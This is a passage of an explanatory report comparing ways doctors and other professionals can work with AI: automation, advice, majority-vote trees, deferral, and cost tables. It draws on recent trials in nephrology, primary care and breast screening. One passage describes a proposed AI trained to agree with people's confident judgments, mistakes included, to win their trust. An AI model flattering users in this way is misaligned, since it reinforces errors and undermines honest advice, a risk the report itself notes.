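| The human is hardly ever right when the AI is wrong | Automation |
| There are too many options for the human to examine, and the AI's list nearly always includes the best one | Shortlist |
| People mostly keep their right answers and change their wrong ones | Advice |
| Each is often right when the other is wrong, but people can't tell when | Independent votes |
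| The AI's confidence or the type of case predicts who will be right | Send only some cases to a human |

If more than one row applies, the clinic has to try the candidates. It should also repeat the test when the model changes, and occasionally retest the doctors without AI in case they are losing skill.

People may not follow advice from an AI chosen because it is good at the cases they find hard. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who keeps their own answer when confident. When unsure, they follow the AI as often as it agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time when unsure. Their accuracy on the unsure cases rises to 78% with an AI that is right on 90% of those cases but agrees with them on 60% of the confident ones, and to 79% with an AI that is right on 80% but agrees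 on 95%.

Amin, Yin and Khanna propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to help where they aren't. This raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with using an ordinary AI, although the researchers simulated people's decisions with a formula based on recorded accuracy and confidence. Agreeing with people's confident mistakes to win their trust also seems risky in a hospital.

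### Recent studies that measured all three

Doctors diagnosed kidney cases much more accurately with an AI's help, but still much less accurately than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, for their top three diagnoses in difficult written cases. Doctors included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions, while GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time. This result falls in what Kong and colleagues call the automation region.

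The doctors gave up a right answer because of a wrong suggestion in one of 69 responses. But when they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, they corrected theirs in only 85 of 178 responses. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the main thing to improve now is how doctors receive and use suggestions. They don't recommend automation, because written cases leave out much of the mess of real patient records.

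A different way of working together brought doctors' scores much closer to the AI's. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, and neither team's score was significantly different from the AI's statistically. That comparison rests on only 30 AI responses, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

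Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem with using a chatbot for a second opinion. They had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that answer influenced it anyway. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should get each one without revealing the other.

Good results on written cases may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the clinicians added anything to the AI.

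People added the most in the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Alone, they got just over a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Together they got 81.7%, while someone who always knew which of a team's AIs to believe would have got only about three-quarters. People's answers differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time, so most of their contribution came from choosing well between the AIs. They evidently recognised many right answers that they couldn't have produced, which the kidney doctors often failed to do. A low score is therefore not enough reason to leave people out.

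In forecasting how new business ventures would do, the best model was more accurate than the best human expert, and combining their rankings gave a worse forecast than the model's alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, lower than the model's own. The study combined the rankings after both had finished, so it doesn't rule out gains from discussing forecasts together. A weaker forecaster can still help if its errors are unrelated to the stronger one's, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

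Other studies of business forecasts give mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that automated forecasts did best in a retail field experiment when demand was very uncertain and the forecast horizon was short, but that combining experts with AI gave better estimates of how long tasks would take. The clearest gains in professional work come from people who were about as accurate as the AI to begin with, such as the neurologists in *EpiScreen*, and from people who noticed something the AI had missed, such as the lost deliveries in the inventory game.

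### Independent votes with a human tie-breaker

When people can't tell good advice from bad, it may be better not to show them any. In the hybrid confirmation tree, neither human sees the AI's answer, and the second human judges only the cases where the first human and the AI disagree.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The second human had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, although the paper's table lists 20% for one dataset. Berger and colleagues worked out what the tree would have decided from answers that people had given without AI, so nobody used the tree live.

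The humans and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tie-breakers. But the AI was right in more of the disagreements (21% of all cases, against 13% where it was wrong), so the tree was more accurate overall.

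By these rounded averages, tie-breakers settled disagreements correctly in about 21% of all cases, and people given the AI's advice did so in about 17.5%. Always taking the AI's answer would also have given 21%. Much of the tree's advantage over advice therefore seems to come from following the AI more often, which doesn't require a second human. The tree also needs tie-breakers who know something about the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all three on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

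For yes/no questions, the tree always gives the answer that at least two of its three members favour. It is a majority vote in which the third member votes only when the first two disagree. If errors are independent, each human is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then

joint accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)a.

The first term covers cases where both humans are right and either agree with the AI or outvote it. The second covers cases where the humans disagree and the AI's answer decides.

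In a majority vote of two humans and an AI, a member's vote changes the result only when the other two disagree, so the joint gain from each point of that member's accuracy equals the chance that they disagree. If the humans are 70% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the two humans disagree 42% of the time, so one more point of AI accuracy adds 0.42 points to joint accuracy. A human and the AI disagree 34% of the time, so one more point of accuracy for the other human adds 0.34. Improving the AI therefore helps more, unless the same training improves both humans by a point each, which adds 0.68.

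Yet the vote is right only 86.8% of the time, so the AI would do better alone. The vote differs from the AI only when both humans oppose it, and they are right to do so in 4.9% of cases and wrong in 8.1%. With independent errors, the vote beats the AI only if

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a).

An AI that is 90% accurate is right nine times for every error, so each human has to be right at least three times for every error, or 75% of the time. If the AI is 99% accurate, each human needs to be about 91% accurate.

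If the humans tend to make the same mistakes, they have to be more accurate still, because they will more often outvote the AI when it is right. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues found that the AI alone beat the tree in each of six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, even where its lead over people was small.

The tree makes more sense as a replacement for a human committee. Three humans at 70% would be right 78.4% of the time by majority vote and need 2.42 judgments per case if the third voted only to break ties. The tree with the 90% AI needs 1.34 human judgments. In the six datasets, it beat three-person votes by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* notes that most organised breast screening programmes in Europe already have two radiologists read each scan, usually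 with consensus or arbitration when they disagree. An AI could replace one of the two readers in these programmes.

The most skilled person should usually break ties. Under the formula for independent errors, accuracy is the same whichever of the two people does this, but the tie-breaker sees only the disputed cases, so giving that role to the more skilled person leaves them fewer cases to review. In five of the ten datasets, giving the least accurate third of people a highly accurate tie-breaker raised accuracy by 17 points more than giving them AI advice did.

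### Sending only some cases to a human

The tree still needs a human for every case. *Learning to defer* avoids this by training a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a human. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and describes later methods that train the classifier together with the rule for passing cases on.

For each case, the system estimates how likely the AI and the human are each to be right. It passes the case to the human if the human's advantage is worth more than the human's time. To learn to make these estimates, the system needs past cases with both the human's answer and the correct one, because passing on a case the AI is unsure about doesn't help if the human would also get it wrong.

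Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of cases and 55% of the time on the rest, which makes 85% overall. A human is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If the system recognises the quarter where the AI is weaker and passes those cases to the human, joint accuracy is 91.25%. If either partner then improves evenly across all cases, the joint gain is proportional to the share of cases that partner handles. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.75 points if the AI gains it and 0.25 if the human does.

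*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) measured the benefit of learning how to route small photographs between a classifier and three groups of human annotators. The researchers added noise to the human labels, so each group was right only about 44% of the time. Learned routing sent images to groups that were more likely to label them correctly. It was also more accurate than a rule that used the classifier when it was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked a group at random.

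Breast screening provides evidence from real patients, though the AI systems used sort scans by risk and don't learn where each radiologist errs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises Sweden's MASAI trial, in which about 90% of scans went to one radiologist with AI support. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 5.1 without it, with the same rate of false alarms and 44.3% less work. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them.

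The choice of cut-off matters too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled one way of sorting scans that would have saved 44% of the work but missed one cancer that routine reading had found, and another that would have saved 37% and missed none.

Giving each case to only one partner wastes whatever the other knows about it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the human and the machine have different information and each has exactly a 50% chance of being right on every case. The system can't do better than 50% no matter how it divides the cases, but a predictor that combined both kinds of information could.

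An organisation also needs to know that the answers it releases without review are good enough. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts evaluate a sample of the AI's answers, and that the organisation then automate as much as it can while controlling the error rate among released answers. Checking the sample takes a fair amount of work, because experts would have to review 299 randomly chosen answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong.

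### Human time, errors and improvements

The most accurate arrangement may not be worth its cost. Take the same human and AI, at 80% and 85%, and suppose that each human judgment costs $20. That is ten minutes at $120 an hour, slightly less time than the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent on each case. The cost per case is the human time plus the error rate multiplied by the price of an error. (The table leaves out the cost of running the AI and assumes that human and AI errors are independent within each kind of case.)

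| Arrangement | Human judgments per case | Error rate | Cost if an error costs $50 | If it costs $200 | If it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 15.0% | $7.50 | $30.00 | $150.00 |
| Human alone | 1 | 20.0% | $30.00 | $60.00 | $220.00 |
| Human takes the harder quarter | 0.25 | 8.75% | $9.38 | $22.50 | $92.50 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1.29 | 8.8% | $30.20 | $43.40 | $113.80 |

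Automation is cheapest if an error costs less than $80. Above that, passing the harder quarter of cases to a human is cheapest. This is about as accurate as the tree and takes a fifth of the human time, but it works only if the system can identify the harder cases. If it passed on a random quarter, the error rate would be 16.25%, worse than the AI alone. The tree works without identifying the hard cases, and it is cheaper than automation once an error costs more than about $416.

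An algorithm's advice can take up time instead of saving it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. Giving every error the same weight can also mislead. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so software that cleared every patient would be over 99% accurate while missing every cancer. A clinic therefore has to weigh missed cancers and false alarms separately.

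Whether to train people or improve the model also depends on the arrangement. Suppose an organisation has 200 doctors and 100,000 cases a year, and each error costs $200. Raising joint accuracy by one percentage point would then save $200,000 a year. The next table shows the yearly value of a one-point gain in every doctor's accuracy or in the AI's. The figures for the tree include savings from fewer tie-breaks.

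| Arrangement | Every doctor improves | AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $200,000 | $0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | $130,000 | $76,000 |
| Human takes the harder quarter | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| AI alone | $0 | $200,000 |

With the tree, that extra point is worth up to $650 a year per doctor. If doctors see only the harder quarter of cases, it is worth up to $250, unless the training focuses on cases like those. An organisation should therefore choose the arrangement before deciding what to improve.

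It should also ask how long an improvement will last. The value of training a doctor is lost when the doctor leaves, but paying to improve a model may be a waste if the next version is better anyway. In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. No team combined professionals with bots, so these results show how fast the bots improved but not how well the two would forecast together.

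Some reasons for keeping a human have nothing to do with accuracy. A person can be legally and morally accountable for a decision, but software can't, and Berger and colleagues point out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Patients may not want a machine to make a grave decision about them, and a hospital needs staff who can carry on when the software fails. These reasons limit which arrangements an organisation can choose. If a human has to approve every diagnosis, the clinic in the example can't automate any of them, but it can use the tree, where at least one human has independently reached each final answer. With errors at $200 each, the tree would cost the clinic about $21 more per case than passing on only the harder quarter of cases.
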